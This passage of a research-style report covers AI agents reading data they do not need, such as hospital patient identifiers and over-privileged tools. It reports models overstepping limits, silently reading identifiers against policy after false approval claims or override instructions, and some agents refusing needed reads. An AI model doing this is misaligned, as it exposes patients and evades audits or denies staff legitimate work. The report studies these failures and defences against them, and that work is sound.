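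In one trial, Qwen had to stage a patient's kidney disease under the strictest policy, and the user claimed that all tool calls were approved. Qwen noted in its reasoning that the policy restricted the identifier tool, but it treated the user's instruction as overriding the policy and called the tool. Its answer contained no identifier, so this was a case of silent access.

Lee and colleagues use three main measures for the tasks that need no identifiers. In the formulas below, N is the number of trials, S is the number in which the model read identifiers but included none in its answer, and V is the number in which it read identifiers and included at least one.

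| Measure | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation rate | (S + V) / N | How often the model read identifiers it didn't need |
| Silent access rate | S / N | How often it did so without leaving a trace in the answer |
| Audit gap | S / (S + V) | The share of these reads that a check of the answers would miss |

Under the strictest policy, Qwen read identifiers silently in 216 of 3,500 trials, a silent access rate of 6.2%. Dividing that rate by the audit gap gives the tool invocation rate. The audit gaps of DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen ranged from 48% to 93% under this policy. If Qwen's gap was 93%, it read identifiers in about 232 trials, a tool invocation rate of 6.6%. If its gap was 48%, it read them in 450 trials, a rate of 12.9%. Checking every answer would catch 16 reads in the first case and 234 in the second, but would miss the 216 silent reads in both.

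The audit gap measures how little a model's answers reveal about its reads, so it has to be considered together with how often the model reads identifiers. A low gap isn't necessarily good, because a model that reads identifiers in every trial and prints them all has a gap of zero. A model that reads them twice in a thousand trials and never repeats them has a gap of 100%.

The text search can miss a paraphrase, such as an answer that gives the patient's birth year in words, so some reads counted as silent may have left a trace. The researchers therefore treat the silent access rate as an upper bound.

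### What the five models read

Claude Opus 4.8 did not call the identifier tool in any of the 14,000 trials that didn't require it, even when the adversarial system prompt told it to use every tool. Without that prompt, GPT-5.5 made almost no unnecessary identifier reads. According to the study's abstract, GPT-5.5 made none, but the detailed results include some under both the adversarial and plain prompts.

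The other three models read unneeded identifiers in 10.5% to 24.4% of trials, averaged over the three ordinary system prompts. These averages give equal weight to seven framings, six of which put some kind of pressure on the agent, so they should not be taken as the rate to expect in a hospital. When the request was direct, the rates were 0.3% to 1.3%. At those rates, an agent handling Scout's 80,465 tasks would still make about 240 to 1,050 such reads.

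Stricter system prompts reduced the unneeded reads but did not eliminate them. This is how the silent reads under the strictest policy were distributed, with 500 trials per framing:

| Model | All silent reads | After an override | After a full-record instruction | After claimed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77 | 17 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 39 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 216 | 25 | 0 | 191 |

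At this level, the models made no silent reads after a direct request, a claim of authority, a demand for a format or an appeal to urgency. So for these three models, a clear policy seems enough to prevent silent reads as long as nobody contradicts it.

Claimed approval had the worst results, with Qwen silently reading identifiers in 38.2% of those trials. A plausible reason is that the user says somebody has already dealt with the policy, rather than asking the agent to break it, and the agent can't check. GPT-OSS shows the opposite pattern, with no silent reads after claimed approval and 38 after a blunt instruction to ignore the restrictions. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that resists one of these framings will resist the other. It would be safer to record approvals in a system that users can't write to from the chat, and have the software check there.

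The researchers use the models' reasoning only as secondary evidence of why the models made these choices, because a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Their keyword method for sorting the reasons was also rough, agreeing with two other models on only 65.4% of the traces that those two had classified the same way.

All of these trials took place in May and June 2026, and newer models have appeared since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, describes this successor to Opus 4.8 as much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. That claim is about behavior in general, so a hospital would still have to test the model with its own tools.

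### Needed reads that the agent skips

The study includes tasks that require the identifier tool because a model can score perfectly on unneeded reads by never opening it. Under one of the system prompts, Opus 4.8 skipped the needed read in 308 of 2,000 trials of these tasks (15.4%). If an employee asked an agent to verify a patient's phone number and it skipped the read, the employee would have to look up the number in the chart.

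A refusal is usually less harmful than exposing a Social Security number, but it can lead people to work around the restriction. Staff who are refused on every sixth or seventh request may start pasting identifiers into the chat themselves or ask for a tool with broader access.

The researchers also examined whether answers were more complete when the model had read identifiers. GPT-5.4 scored answers to the clinical tasks from 1 to 4 without being told which ones came after the model had read identifiers. The comparison used equal numbers of answers from each framing, with 497 per group for DeepSeek and Qwen and 161 for GPT-OSS. The models chose when to read identifiers, and the two groups could differ in patients and tasks, so Lee and colleagues don't interpret a difference in scores as an effect of reading. A hospital can't use these scores to justify giving an agent access to a passport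 number, which has no obvious bearing on the stage of someone's kidney disease.

### Gates in front of the identifier tool

A gate is a check that allows or blocks a tool call before it runs. The researchers collected 5,188 identifier-tool calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the strictest policy and applied three gates to all of them. DeepSeek judged its own calls in the first gate, and Opus 4.8 judged them in the second. The third was a fixed rule that checked whether the researchers had labeled the task as requiring identifiers.

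The two models acting as gates received the user's request, the policy, the tool's description, the proposed call and DeepSeek's reasoning. They received no identifiers, so the check exposed no more of the patient's data. But a false claim of approval in the request could in principle have misled them too.

The false-allow rate is the share of the 1,356 unneeded calls in this set that a gate lets through. The false-deny rate is the share of the 3,832 needed calls that it blocks. Without a gate, the rates are 100% and 0%. The fixed rule scores 0% on both because it looks up the same labels that define an error.

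The instructions for DeepSeek and Opus 4.8 contained the criterion behind the labels, but not the labels themselves. The models were told to block the tool for any task that could be solved with clinical and laboratory fields, and to allow it for tasks such as verifying identity or matching records. A gate given this criterion nearly eliminated the silent reads.

Lee and colleagues describe the gates' performance as an upper bound because whoever wrote the instructions had already worked out which tasks need identifiers. A hospital would have to do the same for every kind of request its staff might make. This is easy for "what stage is this patient's kidney disease?" but much harder for "help me prepare for this afternoon's clinic", which might include phoning someone.

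The test was easier than real use in other ways. The false-deny rate covers only direct and urgent requests, and every call came from one model. The researchers did not test what an agent does after a refusal, when it might try again with a better excuse or look for the patient's name in a letter instead. They also did not test false claims of approval planted by prompt injection.

A gate also can't add a read that the agent never proposed. The 3,832 needed calls came from 4,000 trials, so DeepSeek had skipped the identifier tool in at least 168 trials before any gate was involved.

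*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least-privilege controls should be judged by how often they wrongly block legitimate requests, how much delay they add and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they stop. Lee and colleagues want people to be able to override a wrong denial if someone attests to the need and the system logs it, because people may try to get around a block that has no exceptions.

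### Real charts don't keep identifiers in one place

In the experiment, an agent can read a direct identifier only by calling the identifier tool. Hospital letters and reports, however, routinely contain names, addresses and combinations of details that can identify someone, as Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) observe in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*.

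Two recent papers count the identifiers in medical notes. For *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 pediatric cancer notes from a Texas hospital. Only three notes had none. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,229 in 1,381 Stanford notes, which were chosen for variety and were mostly much shorter. Both counts are broader than the experiment's ten kinds of data because they include doctors' names and dates, which made up 72.1% of the Texas total.

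An agent that opens a note to find out why a doctor stopped a drug will therefore read identifiers almost every time. On such a chart, the tool invocation rate would be close to 100% for every model, so it would not distinguish careful agents from careless ones. Canaries would also be hard to place, because nobody has a complete list of the identifiers to replace. An expert reviewed 49 items that language models had redacted but the Texas annotators had not marked, and all 49 were real identifiers.

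The labels are also open to dispute. The researchers used clinical guidelines and the tools' specifications to decide which tasks needed identifiers, and no clinician reviewed their decisions. A careful doctor might want a name and date of birth to confirm that the agent has the right chart before changing a patient's diabetes medication. The clinical tools also withheld dates, which an agent needs to identify the "latest" result in the potassium question.

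Judging each call as a whole can also understate over-acquisition. If an agent asked to verify a date of birth gets the patient's passport number in the same response, the study still counts that call as necessary. Zhang and colleagues instead judge whether each field is necessary when a task depends on record fields, and they put no pressure on the agent.

The tools in this synthetic setting answered every request immediately, without checking authorization. A hospital's access rules might have blocked some of these calls. On the other hand, agents might use many real tools more freely than the experiment's restricted tool, because those tools have no warning in their description.

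For these reasons, an unneeded read in this study is not a HIPAA violation, and the researchers don't present it as one. An agent that obeys a doctor who types "pull up the full chart first" may be acting within the kind of broad policy that HHS allows for treating clinicians, even though the experiment counts the read as unnecessary. It would be harder to defend an agent that opens the same fields because a billing clerk wrote that someone had approved it.

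## Benchmarks of how much agents read and which tools they choose

Lee and colleagues tested how medical agents used one restricted tool. In four other studies from 2026, agents could choose among several files, tools or sources, and the researchers made sure that a narrow choice was enough for the task. Most of the agents still took more than they needed, though how often varied widely by model and test.

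### Seven ways of reading too much

*PrivacyPeek* contains 1,182 invented cases from 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and human resources. The agent receives an ordinary request and eight tools, and it can take at most six steps.

Each case tests one of seven kinds of over-acquisition. The agent may open an unrelated file with an ordinary name, an unrelated file whose name indicates sensitive content, such as a list of passwords, or a file marked confidential. It may open a more detailed version of the right document in another format, load records from the wrong period, or request every field when the task needs two. It may also collect evidence for a sensitive inference. For example, an agent asked for a customer's loyalty points might also read a list of purchases that suggests a pregnancy.

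Zhang and colleagues set each task's minimum scope, the items it can't be completed without, before they ran any model. In one case, a committee asks for a scholarship report in a Word file, which contains the grades and financial details the committee needs. A spreadsheet of the same name adds the student's psychiatric treatment and is out of scope because the committee doesn't need it. The rule also excludes information useful only for confirmation, so an agent that checks a second source out of caution can count as reading too much.

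Software then searches everything the tools returned for items the researchers had listed as out of scope. The last column below is calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases in which the agent read surplus data | Share of those cases in which the answer revealed no protected fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 81% |
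| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 77% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 64% |

Checking only the answers would have missed most of the over-acquisition for every model. But agents often disclosed the surplus data later, when the researchers switched off the tools after each task and asked about the sensitive fact. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed it in 88% of the cases in which it had read too much. Agents also disclosed protected facts in an average of 13% of all cases without any detected over-acquisition.

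Every case includes a temptation to read too much, so the 52% for Claude Sonnet 4 does not estimate how often an office assistant would do so in ordinary use.

### When a narrow tool fails

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests which tools agents pick. It has 544 scenarios, each with three narrower and three broader tools. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can either use the normal HR procedure or write directly to the employee database, skipping the usual checks. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools in a scenario could do the job alone.

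In the benchmark, the first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the broad tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. A scenario counts against the agent if it uses a broad tool before it has tried all three narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures of narrow tools seem to cause much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more it chose one after a narrow tool had failed, and in another 35 it did so after two had failed.

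The benchmark is less directly about reading than *PrivacyPeek* is, because only 99 of its scenarios concern access to too much data. The rest involve risks such as administrator rights, skipped approvals or permanent changes. In those 99 scenarios, the rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.1% for GPT-5.2 and 38.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

### Delaying a broad tool or avoiding it

An agent can score well on this measure and still use a broad tool almost every time. If it tries each narrow tool once and then uses a broad one, the scenario doesn't count against it, even though calling any of the narrow tools again would have worked.

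Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026 and counted every use of a broad tool. They also tested two remedies. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The other was a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". These are the results for the five larger models, with neither remedy and with both:

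| Model | Broad tool before trying every narrow one | Any use of a broad tool | Task completed without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

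Labels alone mostly delayed the use of broad tools. For Qwen3.5-397B, they halved early use, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but reduced use at any point only from 77.2% to 73.0%. A scenario in which the agent has to publish an article shows why. Without labels or the instruction, the agent switched to a broad tool after one error. With labels alone, it tried all three narrow tools once and then used the same broad tool. With labels and the instruction, it tried the first narrow tool again, which worked.

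The content of the labels mattered. When the labels instead gave each tool's typical response time in the same format, early use of broad tools didn't fall significantly for any model, and it rose by 12 points for DeepSeek-v3.2.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broad tool, but without the remedies it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping protects the data and may be right in a real outage, but here one more attempt would have completed the task.

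These rates are not very stable. Llama 3.1 8B used broad tools early in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but in only 12.9% of the rerun, where, after the first error, it often called tools that didn't exist. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once. Their labels separated narrow from broad tools perfectly in every scenario, which a company's own labels may not do.

### Asking the user or opening the account

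In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistant agents 55 tasks that each required one missing fact. For instance, to book a ride after a flight, the agent needs the arrival terminal. It can get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page or opening the user's private travel account, which also contains passport and payment details.

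Five open-weight models opened the confidential source in an average of 30% of valid runs, ranging from 10% for gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Gemma 4. When the system prompt said that the user couldn't respond, the average rose to 45%, and all five models were between 42% and 49%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b had been low because it could ask the user, and it relied on the user alone in 58% of its ordinary runs. A company that tests an agent while staff are available to answer could therefore see it open confidential sources much less often than it would when working overnight.

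Telling the agent that the request was urgent made almost no difference. The kind of information mattered more, although each kind had only five tasks. One model, Nemotron Cascade 2, opened the confidential source in 2% of runs involving private communications and 73% of runs involving biometric or genetic data.

The study ranks asking the user as the least intrusive option and opening a confidential account as the most intrusive. This order makes sense for an arrival terminal, but some tasks require the agent to ask for a photo or a voice recording, which may be more intrusive than reading a document. A public profile can also contain personal data that the GDPR protects. The account in the study belongs to the person who gave the task, whereas a hospital or HR agent usually reads information about somebody else.

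### Whether stronger models read more

In *PrivacyPeek*, models that completed more tasks generally read more surplus data. The rank correlation across the ten models was 0.818, where 1 would mean an identical order. The pattern remains among completed tasks, so weak models giving up early does not fully explain it. In those tasks, the rate of surplus reading was 7.6% for the smallest Llama model and 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. More capable agents probably search more before they answer.

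Completing more tasks doesn't have to mean reading more surplus data, however. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and read surplus data less than half as often. The correlation between the two is based on ten models from four families, so it may also be due in large part to how each company trains its models.

ToolPrivBench suggests the opposite, because its worst results came from small models and two of its three best came from models made by leading American companies. The models it tested were slightly newer, so the difference might reflect training for more restraint, but two other studies make that explanation doubtful.

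*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of tools an agent called with the number it needed. The ratio rose from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and from 1.50 for Qwen3.6-Flash to 1.74 for Qwen3.7-Max. Part of the DeepSeek increase may reflect the newer model's greater ability, since the older model missed more of the tools it needed.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best result in ToolPrivBench. It failed 40.3% of the time when choosing one of 20 skills (written procedures for a type of task), usually by picking one with more power than the task needed. It failed 56.8% of the time when choosing tools for a given skill. Its failure rate in the original ToolPrivBench study was 2.6%. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the tasks and the measures.

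*FORTIS* and ToolPrivBench differ in several ways. In *FORTIS* no tool fails, and the broader options are often more convenient because they need fewer details from the agent. When the agent chooses tools in that benchmark, a single unnecessary one counts as a failure, even if it has little power. In ToolPrivBench, the agent passes if it avoids three broad tools, and their descriptions often contain warnings such as "bypassing API validations".

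A plausible explanation for the whole pattern is that more capable models are better at avoiding tools that look dangerous but also read more material that looks relevant. In *PrivacyPeek*, the unneeded material may be a staff list next to the file the agent needs. Half of the excess calls in *OverAct* were exploratory, and these usually fetched more information on the same subject. If this explanation is right, more capable models will help less with data minimization than with misuse of administrator rights. But nobody has run the same models through all of these tests. Li and colleagues also found no consistent trend within model families. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet 4.6 at choosing skills, but GPT-5.5 did worse than the small GPT-5.4-mini.

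All of these results are for older models. The newest models in *PrivacyPeek*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and the newest American models in any of these benchmarks are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but tested Sonnet 4.6. A company choosing an agent today can reuse these tests but should not rely on the percentages.

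### What a known narrow path leaves out

Researchers who build a test know which choice is sufficient, but an agent searching real records often doesn't. In ToolPrivBench, the agent can't know that a second call will succeed. If a real outage lasted all afternoon, an employee with administrator rights might reasonably use them. A public flight-tracking page may also be out of date when the travel account is correct.

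The wording of a request also affects how clear the minimum is. *OverAct* presents the same tasks in precise, moderate and vague wording. Agents called almost exactly the needed tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as needed for vague ones. People who judged a sample of the excess calls considered 93.3% unwanted after precise requests and 63.9% unwanted after vague ones. They welcomed 15.6% of the excess calls after vague requests. These tests are therefore a better guide to precise requests than to vague ones.

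A task may also have several minimum solutions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. About 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the layer that Copilot searches, had no single least-privilege solution, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. The alternatives allow different operations, so a company can't always choose between them by picking the smaller one. *PrivacyPeek* allows for several minimum paths, but accepts only those its designers thought of.

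A test with a known path can therefore overstate the problem. It can also understate the problem, because a test folder holds only a few files while a real mailbox may hold thousands. In *OverAct*, excess calls rose as the number of available tools increased from 4 to 24, and then leveled off.

The results are most useful where the agent could have identified the data it needed before reading it. In one *PrivacyPeek* case, the agent can list the field names in a patient record before it reads any values. If it needs only two laboratory results, it has no need to request every field. A hospital could test its own agent on similar choices. For less clear-cut work, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the people responsible for the task set the scope with a privacy reviewer, and refer ambiguous items to a person.

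### What instructions, labels and training achieve

Specific instructions work better than general ones. Zhang and colleagues tested three privacy instructions on Llama 3.3 70B, which read surplus data in 29.4% of cases without them. A reminder to think about private information reduced this to 22.9%, and telling the agent to be "privacy-aware" reduced it to 20.6%. Adding a list of protected kinds of data reduced it to 16.8%. This last version also reduced over-acquisition in the four other models they tested, but more than half of it remained in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still read surplus data in 36.5% of cases, or about 431 of the 1,182.

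In *PrivacySkills*, a general instruction to prefer the least intrusive source barely reduced the use of confidential sources, from 30.0% to 28.9%. Labels that rated each source as minimal, low or extreme reduced it to 22.7%, and combining the instruction with the labels reduced it to 14.9%. With the labels, the agent can tell which source fits the instruction. The combination also worked best for most models in the tool-label study, although GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks without a broad tool with the instruction alone.

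Wrong labels can lead agents to open confidential sources more often. When Biéchy and colleagues labeled the confidential source "minimal" and the option of asking the user "extreme", agents opened the confidential source in 33.8% of runs, slightly more than with no guidance. Gemma 4 was unaffected, but gpt-oss-120b opened the source more than twice as often as with the instruction alone. A company should therefore check the labels that come with a vendor's tools.

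Asking an agent to justify its tool calls can also make it plan more of them. On vague and moderately precise requests in *OverAct*, agents planned 2.28 times as many tool calls as they needed. When they had to give a reason for each call, the ratio rose to 2.42. When they had to remove calls they couldn't justify, it fell to 1.68, but they dropped some tools they needed.

Training can change an agent's behavior more than a prompt does. Yang and colleagues showed three small Qwen3 models examples of careful tool choice, then had them practice, with rewards for finishing with narrow tools and penalties for using a broad one too early. Qwen3-8B's early use of broad tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The practice scenarios differed from those in the test but followed the same pattern, in which a second call to a narrow tool always works. The model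 may therefore have learned mainly to retry. The study also did not test whether the model would request fewer fields from a patient's record.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably reduce early use of broad tools. The same researchers tested two small models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Both became much safer in that respect, but early use of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense because looking up a patient's potassium value is not a harmful request, and learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily teach a model to complete legitimate tasks with less data.

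In most of these tests, the best remedy removed between a quarter and three-fifths of the unwanted behavior. A hospital could reasonably cite such remedies as part of its efforts to limit access, but they can't guarantee that the agent stayed within the limits on a particular patient's chart.

The most effective instruction in *OverAct* was a list of exactly the tools the task needed. It almost eliminated excess calls, and agents still called 95% of the needed tools. But when the list also included unnecessary tools, agents used more of them, roughly in proportion to how many were listed. Someone therefore has to work out beforehand exactly which tools the task needs. Software outside the model can then enforce that limit, as a later section explains.

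## Limiting what an agent can search, by permission, purpose and time

A prompt that tells an agent to read less works only if the model follows it. Scoped retrieval instead uses separate software to confine each search to part of the collection before the agent gets any results, so the limit doesn't depend on the model. The software needs labels on every record, such as the patient, the type of document, the date and the roles that may read it. When the agent searches for "potassium", the software restricts the search to this patient's laboratory results from the past year, and the agent can't remove those conditions. The agent can then reach only a small amount of data for that task, even if its account could open far more.

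### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose a billing clerk may read 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 notes, and these are as likely as any others to match the clerk's question. The clerk's agent requests the 20 best matches. If the software picks the 20 best from all 100,000 notes and then removes those the clerk may not read, an average of 0.2 notes remain, and about 82% of such searches return nothing. If it excludes the forbidden notes before searching, it returns 20.

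Permission and relevance are often related. If a cardiologist asks about heart rhythm, a permission filter will remove few results, because most of the matching notes come from cardiology, but it may remove nearly all of them if a billing clerk asks the same question.

Filtering results after the search is common. According to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), pgvector, an extension that adds search by meaning to the PostgreSQL database, works this way. This method is often fast, but it can return too few results when few items qualify.

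One remedy is to fetch more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many more with an "inflation factor", the number of items in the index divided by the number the user may read. For the clerk the factor is 100, so the software has to fetch 2,000 notes to end up with 20. While it searches, it also keeps a working list that is usually 5 to 10 times as long as the list of results. That list would grow from 100–200 notes to 10,000–20,000, or up to a fifth of the collection.

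If the software removes the forbidden notes before they reach the agent, the agent has not read them. But the hospital has still processed them, and a single fault in the filter would pass them to the agent. The worst arrangement is to have the model do the filtering, because the forbidden notes are then in its context.

A separate index for each role would avoid the problem, but it duplicates every note that several roles share. In a small example with three roles, Han and colleagues calculate that this takes 1.5 times the storage. Their system, Veda, groups notes by the exact combination of roles that may read them, then copies some groups and merges others to stay within a storage limit. In their tests, it was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as an earlier system, SIEVE. The merged groups can still contain forbidden notes, so Veda reduces the work of filtering but does not eliminate it. For users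 who may read most of the collection, they found that one shared index with filtering afterwards was more efficient.

The database can also enforce permissions itself, row by row, so that a mistake in the agent's software can't bypass them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such protections, reports a test in which this reduced leaks between customers from two in 1,000 queries (0.2%) to none. That difference is small, so the design is a better argument for this control than the test result. The control depends on correct labels, and the survey describes another defense that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents had wrong labels.

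The search index needs protection too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that attackers can recover the approximate content of a text from the list of numbers that represents it in the index. If a hospital restricts access to its notes but not to the index, an attacker could still learn roughly what the notes say.

Limits by patient and date use the same mechanism, as in Scout's one-patient searches and two-year window. A date limit has to fit the question. If the agent needs the latest potassium value, searching for the newest result of any date returns less data than a one-year window and can't miss a value from 13 months ago. Any date limit on allergies would be dangerous, because a reaction to penicillin in 2009 still matters.

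### Limits by purpose

The manager was allowed to read Jonas's grievance letter, so even perfect permissions would not have kept it out of an answer about a late project. *Protection Is Not One Event* notes that zero unauthorized retrieval "says nothing about what happens when the user *is* authorized". To exclude the letter, the software would also need information about the purpose of the search.

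Database researchers worked on these limits long before AI agents existed. In 2002, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues proposed in *Hippocratic Databases* that privacy should be a basic responsibility of database systems, an idea they took from the Hippocratic oath. eWeek's *IBM at Work on Hippocratic Database* lists purpose specification, consent, limited collection and limited use among the design's ten principles. According to *Database Security* (2010), a history of the field, each query includes its purpose, and the system checks the user, the data and the purpose against a table of authorizations. At that time, efficiency and the handling of retention periods were unsolved.

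Byun, Bertino and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, developed the labels further. Each piece of data can have several allowed purposes, and a privacy officer can also prohibit some. They arranged the purposes in a hierarchy, as *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) notes in a short account of this research, so permission for billing can also cover billing appeals. Here is how a hospital might label four kinds of data for the appeal over a night of heart monitoring:

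| Data | Allowed purposes | Prohibited purposes | Query for treatment | Query for a billing appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium results | Treatment, billing | None | Returned | Returned |
| Psychiatric note | Treatment | Billing | Returned | Withheld |
| Insurance number | Billing | None | Withheld | Returned |
| Home address | Treatment, billing | Billing appeals | Returned | Withheld |

Prohibitions are useful for information such as a home address. Billing staff need it to send a bill, but an appeal to the insurer doesn't require it.

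For data that fits neither list, Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, added purposes that apply only under certain conditions. A hospital could use this to release a psychiatric note for an appeal only if the insurer had refused to pay for psychiatric treatment.

In an ordinary billing program, a programmer has fixed the purpose of a search, but an agent may fill it in itself. The agent might then try "treatment" after "billing" fails, or believe a user who claims that somebody has approved the search. It is safer to take the purpose from where the task began, such as the queue of refused claims.

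Limiting an agent's access by purpose is harder when the request is typed into a chat window. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that converts each request into a short-lived certificate. Even if the agent is generally allowed to use a tool, it can't do so unless the current request justifies it. The proposal mainly concerns actions with side effects, and by the paper's own account, a certificate does not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose.

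Labels also fail if the purposes are too broad. "Improving services", an example from Kochar and colleagues, would let almost any query through.

Free text is also difficult to limit, because a discharge letter may contain both the potassium result that an appeal needs and a paragraph about depression that it doesn't. If the hospital labels the letter as a whole, it has to release or withhold the two together.

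### AirGapAgent: choosing the data before the agent starts

Where nobody has labeled the data, a model can choose what a task needs. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tried this with personal assistants that answer questions from outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. One model, the minimizer, receives the user's task and whole profile, and passes on only the fields that seem necessary. A second model receives only those fields and talks to the restaurant. The minimizer finishes before the conversation starts, so the restaurant can't influence its choice.

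The researchers invented 20 users with 26 facts each, including their allergies, medications and religious beliefs. In the main test with Gemini Ultra, an assistant with the full profile shared 98.9% of the information it should have shared and withheld 94.4% of what it should have withheld. When questions came with an invented reason to answer, such as a claim that aliens would otherwise attack the Earth, it withheld only 45.2% of what it should have. With the minimizer, it withheld 96.7% when asked such questions, but in ordinary conversations it shared only 88.7% of the information it should have shared.

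The minimizer needs a precise task. On the full set of questions, the system withheld 96.8% of private information when the minimizer was given the scenario, such as booking a flu vaccination, but only 68.6% when the minimizer was given just the general area, such as health. A request as vague as "Help me with my patients this afternoon" would probably also cause the system to withhold less.

These models are now old, and Gemini Ultra probably scored higher because it had also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share. A more basic objection is that the minimizer reads everything, so the design moves the over-acquisition to another model. That may be acceptable for 26 facts, but a minimizer for a hospital chart would have to read two years of notes to decide that the agent needs one potassium value. The hospital would still benefit if it ran the minimizer on its own servers and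 used an outside company's model only for the agent, because that company would receive much less of the chart.

### Labels that follow the data

An agent can properly read a record and still send its contents to the wrong place. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data and keeping the label attached whenever the agent copies or combines the data.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft. FIDES can label a document with a list of the people who may read it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends an email, the software checks that every recipient is allowed to read its text.

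The researchers used labels for who may read data and how far the agent can trust its source, but the same rule would work for purposes. Suppose an agent summarizes potassium results that it may use for treatment and billing, together with a psychiatric note that it may use only for treatment. The summary may then be used only for treatment, so the software would keep it out of an appeal letter.

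Software can't determine which parts of its context a model used to write a sentence, so it has to treat the whole context as used. The label on a single psychiatric note can therefore restrict every message the agent writes afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can quickly become too restrictive in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every item carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one item from another.

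FIDES reduces the problem by hiding restricted results from the main model. The model receives only a name, such as "result 3", which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the task depends on the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for resistance to prompt injection, FIDES using GPT-4o with these checks in force completed 8% more tasks on average than a simpler agent. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more.

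Hiding results also limits what the main model reads, although the second model still reads the full text. A person can make exceptions, for instance by approving one sentence from a restricted note for the appeal. But labels follow only the text that an agent passes on, and its decisions can also reveal what it read. If an agent reads a note and then contacts the psychiatric clinic, anyone who sees the message can guess what the note was about. Labels also don't stop an agent from opening a file it doesn't need, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends them in addition to least privilege.

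### What a narrow search can miss

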